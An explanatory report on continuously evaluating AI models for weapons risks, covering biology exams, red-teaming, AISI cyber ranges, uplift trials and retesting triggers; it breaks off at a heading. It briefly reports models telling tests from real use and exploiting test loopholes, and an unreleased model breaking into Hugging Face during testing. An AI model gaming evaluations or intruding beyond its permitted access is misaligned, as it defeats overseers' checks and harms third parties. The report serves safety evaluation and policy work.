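# Continuous Monitoring and Interdisciplinary Governance of AI for Weapons Risks

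## What does it mean to monitor AI for weapons risks continuously?

Continuous monitoring of AI for weapons risks means repeating comparable measurements of AI systems over time, so that people notice early when a system becomes able to help someone develop, acquire or use a weapon. The results inform decisions about what a company releases, to whom, and with what safeguards. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared body of evidence on advanced AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of the resulting report, found that most efforts to manage the risks remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into law.

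### Two kinds of weapons risk

A general-purpose AI model, such as one behind a commercial chatbot, could help someone make or use a weapon that contains no AI, whether a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, an explosive, or malicious software. Armed forces can also put AI inside weapons. Diplomats have argued for years over autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The risk from misuse of a general-purpose model depends on who gets the help and how much it adds to what they could already do. When AI is inside a weapon, the user is usually an army, and the concern is whether the weapon behaves as its commanders intend and the law requires.

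The two risks are mostly discussed in separate forums. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) describes how the UN talks on autonomous weapons have covered only military development, while the talks on the UN's Global Digital Compact largely excluded the weaponisation of civilian AI because military matters were outside their scope. Some cases, such as civilian drones, fall between the two. These drones increasingly navigate by themselves and track people, and both states and armed groups have been quick to use those features in war. DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones, opposes any combat use of its products, but fighters in Ukraine have used them on a massive scale.

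The public record on misuse of general models contains more warnings than cases. Ken McCallum, head of the British security service MI5, said on 13 October 2026 that his service had caught terrorists trying to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods with AI. He put most emphasis on AI's potential to help with biological weapons, which he called "not yet realised", as LBC reported in *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. In September the US company Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News reported the company's claim in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. There is no public evidence of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) starting a biological weapons project by itself, as Homeland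 Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states.

### Basic terms

Dual-use knowledge or technology serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. The US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term in the 1990s for technologies with both peaceful uses and uses in weapons of mass destruction. Export-control officials now commonly use it for anything with both civilian and military uses. Software that lets a drone follow a cyclist for a film crew is dual-use. Boulanin and colleagues concede that pick-up trucks are too, in a loose sense, but they see AI as different because it lowers the skill that some harmful acts require, lets one actor work at a much larger scale, and might open new ways to do harm.

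Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with only the other resources they have. Suppose a hundred beginners try to repair a bicycle gear with a web search, and forty succeed. Another hundred have a web search and an AI model, and sixty succeed. The uplift is 20 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. Uplift depends on how well the comparison group does, so a model could reproduce the whole repair manual and still give no uplift if the people with only a web search found the same manual.

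A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or government has said in advance that stronger protection is needed. Setting the threshold early keeps people from arguing for a higher one as AI systems approach it.

Safeguards are measures that limit misuse. For example, the developer of a homework helper for schools can train the model to decline to write a pupil's essay, add a filter that blocks finished essays before they reach the pupil, and reserve some functions for teachers with verified accounts. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, use the same types of safeguards to limit weapons misuse.

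An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers it learned in training, are published so that anyone can download and run it. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can tighten a filter overnight or close an account. Once it publishes the weights, it can't recall the copies or control them in this way. Misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace, as IISD noted in *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

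### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that a society can change a technology's course most easily while the technology is new, but knows too little then about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, firms and users depend on the technology, and "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI, which they call the evidence dilemma. Rules made too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed.

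AI is advancing fast enough to make both halves of the problem worse. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. *Silicon meets DNA*, in Hindustan Times, reported that in August Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre, said AI had helped compose complete working genomes for the first time. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infect only bacteria. If a law takes three years to draft, the technology will have changed a great deal by the time it is finished.

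Collingridge's dilemma makes technologies harder to control, but it has not made control impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds many risks that governments managed well. Collingridge regarded nuclear power as a leading example of his dilemma, yet its safety record, like that of civil aviation, turned out far better than critics expected. Both industries have a limited number of facilities or standard designs, technically competent operators, layers of backup, and a habit of learning from small failures. Risk management has worked less well where capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. General-purpose AI seems to belong partly to each group. Frontier models are somewhat like reactors because only a few companies train them, but their uses spread everywhere,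 and the similarity ends once a developer publishes the weights.

Collingridge is often remembered for advising people to watch for errors and to prefer decisions they can correct. Genus and Stirling point out that he also wanted societies to keep several technical options open, so that no single technology becomes indispensable. For AI, this means that monitoring helps only as long as somebody can still act on the findings. Restricting access to a model is correctable in his sense, because access can be widened or narrowed later, whereas releasing its weights is nearly irreversible.

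### The case for measuring again and again

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that governments build their own permanent capacity to track AI, as they already track inflation and road traffic. This would give governments information earlier.

Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement from monitoring. Measurement is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, such as how well a system performs a given task. Monitoring is using measurements over time to detect meaningful changes. Their example is face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project audited commercial systems once and found that they worked unequally well for people of different genders and skin types. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then tested more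 than a hundred systems and published the results in 2019. Whittlestone and Clark wanted to turn such occasional audits into continuous testing, because developers keep updating their systems with new data and a system that passed last year may not pass now.

Governments mostly learned about AI by convening experts, a method that Whittlestone and Clark call "too ad-hoc and slow". They concede that it can be the best method when little is known or when several rapid changes have just happened. But they argue that many developments that deserve an expert panel are easy to spot only if somebody is already watching the data. A panel also assesses the situation at a single moment, which is not enough for questions about trends. For example, only repeated measurements would show that tools for attacking computer systems were improving much faster than tools for defending them. A government could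 then move money to defence.

How much one can predict from such a series is debatable. Whittlestone and Clark thought parts of AI progress were predictable because research on scaling had linked models' performance to the computing power and data used to train them. *Artificial Canaries*, a book chapter on early warning signs, notes that experts disagree substantially about when particular advances will come. That disagreement does little to weaken the proposal, since people who cannot forecast when a change will come have more reason to check for it often.

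A more important limit for weapons risks is that Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal would have governments regularly test only what any customer could buy. They explicitly did not want privileged access to companies' internal property, though they allowed for companies and governments to share confidential information about emerging threats. Ordinary customers see a model with its safeguards on, so a tester with the same access can't easily tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or its filters hide it. The government bodies that now test frontier models therefore need more access than the proposal foresaw.

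Whittlestone and Clark ended with three predictions of what would happen if governments did not act. Some governments did act, at least in part, so what has happened since is an imperfect test of the predictions.

They expected companies to exploit the lack of measurement and deploy technology whose harms fall on others, while governments lacked the tools to respond. Governments still lack such tools. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, calls for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities and warns that without it a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. It is harder to establish that companies have deliberately exploited the lack of measurement. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies chose to add safeguards to new models because their tests could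 not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

They also expected companies to know increasingly more than governments, policymakers to suffer bad surprises, and hurried, imprecise laws to follow. Policymakers have since had such surprises. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, carried a sealed box of test tubes into the office building next to the White House's West Wing to show officials the kind of help a chatbot had given him, according to a commentary from RAND, an American research institute. The 2021 paper proposed replacing one-off expert briefings like this one. Hurried laws have been rarer. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* describes most states as more afraid of regulating too much than too little, with the European Union as the notable exception.

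Their remaining prediction was that private funders would pay for measurement and shape it to suit narrow commercial interests. OpenAI and Anthropic have now committed up to £200 million to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, alongside £100 million from the government, Hindustan Times reported. The lab is meant to speed up medical research and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Clark worked at Anthropic when he made the prediction. It is too early to tell whether company money will skew the lab's work, but a government set the lab up, which is better than what the two authors feared.

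### Why no single discipline is enough

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a formula that security analysts have long relied on:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the actors, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let a threat through, and consequence is the harm that results. Because the terms multiply, a risk is small if any one of them is close to zero. Few people have reliable numbers to put into the formula, but it shows that a test of a model by itself covers only part of the capability of some possible actor, and capability is only part of threat.

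Suppose that a model answers 80 per cent of the questions in a hard biology test correctly. Five people would read that result differently.

- A biologist knows whether a correct answer would work at the bench, and how much of laboratory skill never reaches the page. She can also catch mistakes that sound right. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND went through the transcripts of a 2025 laboratory study with beginners and found that the models had often given wrong advice, as Homeland Security News Wire reported, so missing hand skills were not the only obstacle.
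- A weapons inspector knows that a dangerous substance is not yet a weapon. Inspectors have seen how real programmes obtain equipment, hide their work and fail, so they can say which of the 80 per cent concerns a step that has actually held people back.
- A machine-learning researcher asks whether the score measures ability at all. The questions may have been in the training data. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, which means that a dangerous ability could go undetected.
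- An intelligence analyst knows who might want the help. McCallum said that many terrorists have long wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons and have not found them easy to get. MI5's new AI Threat Assessment Centre draws on other agencies' expertise to "separate the bluster from the realities", in his words, which CNA quoted in *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*.
- A lawyer knows who has to be told about the score, whether any authority can delay the release, and which treaty or criminal law already forbids the conduct in question. The other four may agree that a model is dangerous and still have no power to do anything about it.

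Some institutions now bring several of these people together. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Steph Guerra, a cancer biologist by training who built up NIST's capacity to evaluate AI models for national security vulnerabilities, described her present team as a mix of biosecurity specialists, AI engineers and policy analysts. They may still have different priorities. The Federation of American Scientists observes that cybersecurity and biosecurity experts may ask how AI changes the barriers to misuse, while developers put capability and deployment first. Part of the work is getting each group to state its assumptions clearly enough for the others to test them.

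### The monitoring cycle

In outline, the work runs in a loop:

threat model → test → threshold → disclosure → decision → revision of the test → threat model again

A threat model is a reasoned account of who might do harm, by what steps, and at which step an AI system would make a difference. Testers use it to decide what to look for. They then run an evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do or how well its safeguards hold, and compare the result with a threshold that the developer or a government set beforehand. The developer discloses the result, usually in a system card, a document published at release that describes the model's tests and safeguards. Somebody then decides whether to release the model, restrict it, add safeguards or hold it back. The evidence at that point is seldom conclusive. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 had no proof that their models would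 help a novice build a biological weapon, but acted because they could not rule it out.

Tests also become less useful as models improve and old questions circulate. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several biology tests in OpenAI's November release that he had not seen before. In one, which OpenAI calls exploratory, the model has to predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI built it from 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public, so no model could have read the answers in advance.

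Military systems can go through the same loop with different people. The threat model covers ways a weapon might strike the wrong target, the tests include field trials, much of the disclosure stays inside a defence ministry, and a software update is a reason to repeat the loop.

The loop can fail at any step. *The Closing Window* calls threat modelling for AI nascent and says that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, often miss important capabilities, so even a well-run test may measure the wrong thing. Whittlestone and Clark worried more about the link between disclosure and decision. They thought their own proposal would most naturally fail if the measurement body never quite connected with the parts of government that make decisions, and they advised starting with small pilot projects that each answer a question an official has already asked.

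## How do evaluators measure whether a model could help someone build or use a weapon?

Evaluators have four main methods: giving the model an exam, asking experts to probe it, having it work through a long task by itself, and running a trial in which some people have the model and others don't. The methods closest to real misuse take the most time and people. Most published results concern biology and cyberattacks, though chemistry has its own test, DualChem. With any of these methods, a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

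### Knowledge tests

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a much-cited exam that Jasper Götting of SecureBio and colleagues published in 2025, covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a model called Beam, explains that the questions are relevant to dual-use work but leave out explicitly hazardous material. The test therefore measures risk-relevant knowledge, not whether a person with the model could carry out an attack.

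The questions are hard to guess. Each lists between four and ten statements, and the person or model has to pick out all the true ones. Someone who marks four statements at random has one chance in 16 of being right, and with ten statements the chance falls below one in a thousand. The human experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. They averaged about 22 per cent, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind chatbots.)

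In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities. A model could rank that high while getting many of the questions wrong.

Luca Righetti, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recalls that companies could once help rule out a risk by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology tests. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so companies can no longer offer that reassurance, and a high score is hard to interpret. Experts write the questions in technical language, but people often use the results to predict how much a model would help a beginner. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that a beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

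Scores reported under the same test name can also cover different sets of questions. The Beam developers counted 279 questions in the full virology test, left out the 172 that need images, and reported a result for the remaining 107. Experts scored 21.1 per cent on those 107. Beam's score isn't fairly comparable with that of a model tested on the full set.

### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help out of a model. Unlike a fixed exam, this lets them rephrase a request, follow up on a vague answer and judge whether the advice would work. Casagrande's demonstration to White House officials in 2023 came out of this kind of probing. In April 2026, biosecurity experts warned that chatbots provided information about making pathogens more dangerous with worrying ease, according to the Greek site enikos.gr's account of *New York Times* reporting.

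A successful red-team session proves only that the model can produce the information for someone who knows what to look for. A beginner might not get that far, and there is usually no comparison group to show what the same expert could have found with a search engine. If the red team fails, other people, or the same team with more time, might still get the information. The method also relies on experts to grade the answers, and Zhang and colleagues think models are approaching the point where even experts can't do so reliably.

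Anthropic gave two groups of participants up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring biological weapons, which experts then graded. One group had only the internet, while the other also had Claude without its usual protections. Participants with the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored higher and made fewer errors that the graders considered important, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). The test covered only written plans, and a real attempt would also take practical knowledge, access to materials and persistence.

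A later Anthropic trial, reported in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, tested PhD-level biologists instead of beginners. Those with AI models averaged 0.64 on their plans, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, but the graders considered none of the plans fully viable. There is little evidence from people working with 2026 models, and this trial's results come from the company that sells them.

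### Long tasks for agents

Attacking a company's network takes many more steps than answering an exam question, and any of them can fail. To test whether a model can carry out such a long task, evaluators give an AI agent a goal and let it work on its own. For computer attacks, they use a cyber range, a simulated network that the agent can attack without harming anyone.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16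 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level puzzles, but these test single skills and don't measure whether a model can chain them together.

A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The increase from the earlier version's three successes to six is limited evidence of progress, because if the two versions were equally able, the newer one would still get six or more of their nine successes by chance about 18 per cent of the time. Stronger evidence is that the newer version finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower represents industrial control systems, and no model had finished it before.

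Failing the Cooling Tower range does not necessarily mean that a model lacks skill with industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office-computer sections, so AISI learned little about that skill. A run may also fail because the model is allowed too few tokens (the fragments of text that it reads and writes). AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in each run, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

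Completing a cyber range is firmer evidence, because the agent has done the whole task under test conditions. But the conditions in The Last Ones were easy, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access to them, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

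AISI then built harder cyber ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault ended its twelfth, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

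The results were too consistent for luck to be a plausible explanation, but several conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond, and a standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped to review the range's design, said the result didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation and wasn't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI expected that better software around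 the model, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. This omission matters less for computer attacks than it would for biological weapons, because a program can do the damage itself. Making a biological weapon requires a person to do laboratory work, even if an agent completes every step that can be done on a computer.

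### Trials that compare people

Zhang and colleagues ran an uplift trial entirely on screens. It involved 57 novices and eight sets of biology tasks, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with access to models answered about 17 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 5 per cent for those with only the internet.

Zhang and colleagues describe the first group as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they grow faster than the chance itself. The share of correct answers rose by a factor of about 3.4, which is still a large effect.

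On the virology test, the novices' average rose from 5.1 per cent without models to 27.7 per cent with them, above the experts' 22.2 per cent. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 per cent alone, while novices with models scored 25.3 per cent. The novices evidently didn't get everything they could from the models, so an uplift trial can underestimate what a more skilful user would achieve.

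One task, a virology design problem, showed no uplift. The internet-only group scored 58.2 per cent and the group with models scored 53.4 per cent. Everyone had received the published paper the task was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this is why the models added nothing.

Ten participants with no science background took the written tests, switching between working with models and without them. Switching evens out differences in ability between the two conditions, but ten people is a small sample, and their chatbot habits may not be typical. Another 47 participants, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks.

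The same study is often cited for its finding that 89.6 per cent of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current protections hardly reduce misuse, which seems too strong. Participants who didn't mention difficulty may never have encountered a safeguard, since the virology test, at least, excludes explicitly hazardous material.

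*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on computer attacks that AISI commissioned from RAND. RAND tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI tools. The tools refused requests from half of the participants who had them, and 40 per cent of those refused needed at least three follow-ups. On the easiest of three complete simulated attacks, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, and the share of technically trained participants by 5. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most estimates of how much AI helped on complete attacks were not statistically significant. AI helped novices most with the first questions, perhaps because it gave them the basics and the motivation to continue.

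Participants in the RAND trial used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, while the models AISI tested on its ranges in 2026 were newer and worked alone. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but a government that relied only on the RAND trial would have underestimated what a model could do by the end of the year.

### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

Trials in real laboratories are rare. Anthropic ran one in 2024 on basic biology procedures and found no evidence that Claude had improved people's performance, according to Último Segundo. Other hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants. The trial by Hong and colleagues was much larger, with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. It ran from June to August 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

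An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Their only training was in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, the general use of AI models. They received goals but no instructions, and had to find the right materials in an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

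The five tasks used harmless materials and together resembled the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome as completion of all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. They included o3, the model that had outscored 94 per cent of virologists.

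Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The first rate is 0.79 times the second. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. That range includes both no effect (a ratio of 1) and a doubling of a novice's chance of success (a ratio of 2).

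The range is so wide because only nine people succeeded. If two more people with models had finished, and two fewer without, the counts would have been six and three. Models would then have appeared to double the success rate, even though only four of the 153 participants would have had different results.

The results could have occurred whether models had no effect or doubled the chance of success. If everyone's true chance was 6 per cent, one would expect between four and five successes in each group, which almost exactly matches the real counts of five without models and four with them. If the true chance was 4 per cent without models and 8 per cent with them, one would expect about three successes without models and six with them. Each real count differs from that by two, which can easily happen by luck. The results therefore fit a doubling less well than they fit no effect, but they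 can't rule it out.

So few people finished because they had to succeed at every task. Someone with a 50 per cent chance at each of three independent tasks completes all three only one time in eight. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* makes the same point and adds that differences are easier to detect on individual tasks, where success rates are closer to 50 per cent. When growing cells, 68.8 per cent of participants with access to models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among participants who attended almost every session, but Hong and colleagues did not adjust for making several such comparisons.

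After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helped at all is about 85 per cent. This analysis makes better use of the data than the main result does, but they had not planned it in advance, and an estimate for a typical task is less informative about completing the whole sequence. People with AI models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the staff tracked.

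### How many people would a firmer answer need?

A standard formula gives the approximate number of people needed in each group, where p₁ is the success rate without a model and p₂ the rate with one:

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The values in the first bracket set the standard of proof. As Hong and colleagues planned, they give a 5 per cent risk of seeing an improvement that isn't there and a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The last term matters most, because halving the difference between the two rates roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

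| Difference to detect | Success without and with a model | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| What the trial was designed for | 18.8% and 40.4% | about 75 |
| A doubling from the observed rate | 6.6% and 13.2% | about 350 |
| A 1.4-fold increase from the observed rate | 6.6% and 9.2% | about 1,800 |
| The observed difference in growing cells | 55.3% and 68.8% | about 220 |

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, and 75 per group was enough for the rates they expected. At the rate they observed among people with only the internet, they estimated about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Reliably detecting a doubled success rate would take about 700 people in all, more than four times as many as they had, and detecting a 1.4-fold increase would take about 3,600. It may be more practical to give people longer, so that more finish, or to choose an earlier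 stage of the work as the main result. But the earlier the stage, the less a government can learn from it about whether a novice could finish.

### Does hands-on skill still hold people back?

Many biologists took the Hong trial as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects against misuse. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn through practice and find hard to write down, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The participants' opinions fit this view. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video can show a movement that text can only describe.

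In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, the SecureBio and RAND review of the trial, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) searched the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for another explanation. They concentrated on the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces on a computer before doing anything by hand. According to the notebooks, only 29 people in the group with models had chosen both pieces and a method that could have worked. The original count was 56, because it included everyone who had requested the right materials, and many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Since only 12 people completed the task, the higher count had made poor manual skill seem like the main problem.

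Of the 29 people who chose correctly, 12 succeeded. That is 41 per cent, about twice the 21 per cent for 12 out of 56. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41 per cent as an upper figure, since those who chose wrongly might have failed the lab work even if they had chosen correctly. The people who chose correctly may also have been more capable. Even so, the models' wrong advice accounts for part of what looked like a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, but nobody has yet published a comparable one with 2026 models.

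Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual describes. They consider expert judgement a real barrier and basic laboratory skill a weak one, and they argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic skill. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and about 7,500 students enter the iGEM synthetic biology competition each year.

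Those numbers show that many people can learn laboratory skills, usually with teachers and working equipment around them. They are weaker evidence about someone working alone and in secret. The Hong trial gives some support to both sides. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which specialists had expected beginners to find hard because it depends on practice. Yet very few completed the core tasks, even in a stocked laboratory and with some steps simplified.

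The trial also left out many of the steps between having knowledge and having a usable weapon. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did not combine the tasks into one continuous process. Production at scale and delivery were even further from what the trial tested. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, called the net effect of today's chatbots on biosecurity risk "relatively limited", according to enikos.gr. He thought this might change with models designed specifically for biological research.

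Those who worry more reply that models are getting better at troubleshooting, the stage where isolated beginners tend to give up. Homeland Security News Wire describes the danger as reduced friction, with planning, fixing problems and coordinating work all becoming a little easier and cheaper. The virology test supports this reply on knowledge, but the novices in the Hong trial had access to o3 with its filters off, and it did not measurably help them finish. Until 2026 models are tested in a similar trial, the best-supported view is that AI lowers some of the barriers in the middle of the process, by an amount nobody has measured well, and helps much less with materials and production.

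People with scientific training are also a concern, including the scientists whose attempts Anthropic says it blocked in 2026. Righetti notes that the Hong trial directly tested only whether AI let novices do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. A trial with teams of experts working on new designs would be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer oversight because the results could be dangerous.

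### Cost and timing

Money is a smaller obstacle to better trials than one might expect. The Hong trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to build the virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Evaluators can reuse an exam on each new model, which should make it much cheaper in the long run, but models now beat most exams within months. Righetti considers skilled staff scarcer than money, and four people spent more than a year on the Hong trial.

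Time is a bigger problem, because a company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, during which four new frontier models came out. Righetti proposes that companies keep using quick tests at each release, and that researchers run full trials about twice a year to check what the quick tests predict. He acknowledges that this works only for releases a company can reverse, so developers of open-weight models would need the full trial's results before they publish.

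## When does a model have to be tested again?

*Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo on American defence purchases, found "no established consensus" on how often AI models should be retested. It advised the Department of Defense to study which intervals would suit the risk. Developers of frontier models set their own rules in safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities a company looks for, the thresholds at which it will add protection, and the people who decide. Most of these rules tie retesting to an event, such as a new release, though Anthropic and OpenAI have also set some dates.

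### What makes an old result out of date?

A new release is the obvious reason to test again, but companies also use powerful models internally, sometimes for months, before the public sees them. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing it. A rule tied only to public releases would not have covered that model. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company had no monitoring running on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. An incident like this is strong evidence that an earlier assessment was too low, but it comes only after the damage is done.

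A model can become more capable without any change to its weights. Scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, use tools and check its own work, keeps improving, so an older test may understate what the model can do now. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore treats any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". AISI had the same problem with its cyber ranges, where Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit. Outsiders can also retrain an open-weight model, and the developer may never find out.

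More training is another possible trigger. In its first safety framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. A developer knows this figure without running any test. But OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before, so a model might cross a threshold well before its compute grows sixfold.

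A jump on a general benchmark is often the earliest sign that a model needs to be tested again, because developers run such benchmarks constantly and they cost little. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that evaluations over the previous few days had shown large advances in programming and cybersecurity by its upcoming Astra model. From these results and expert assessments, the company concluded that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that further tests led the company to confirm on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. The confirmation came 25 days after the announcement, so a company that tested only every six months could easily have missed the change.

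Retesting a model on a fixed date doesn't require anyone to notice a change first, so it catches slow change, such as many small updates that each seem too minor to justify a new assessment.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

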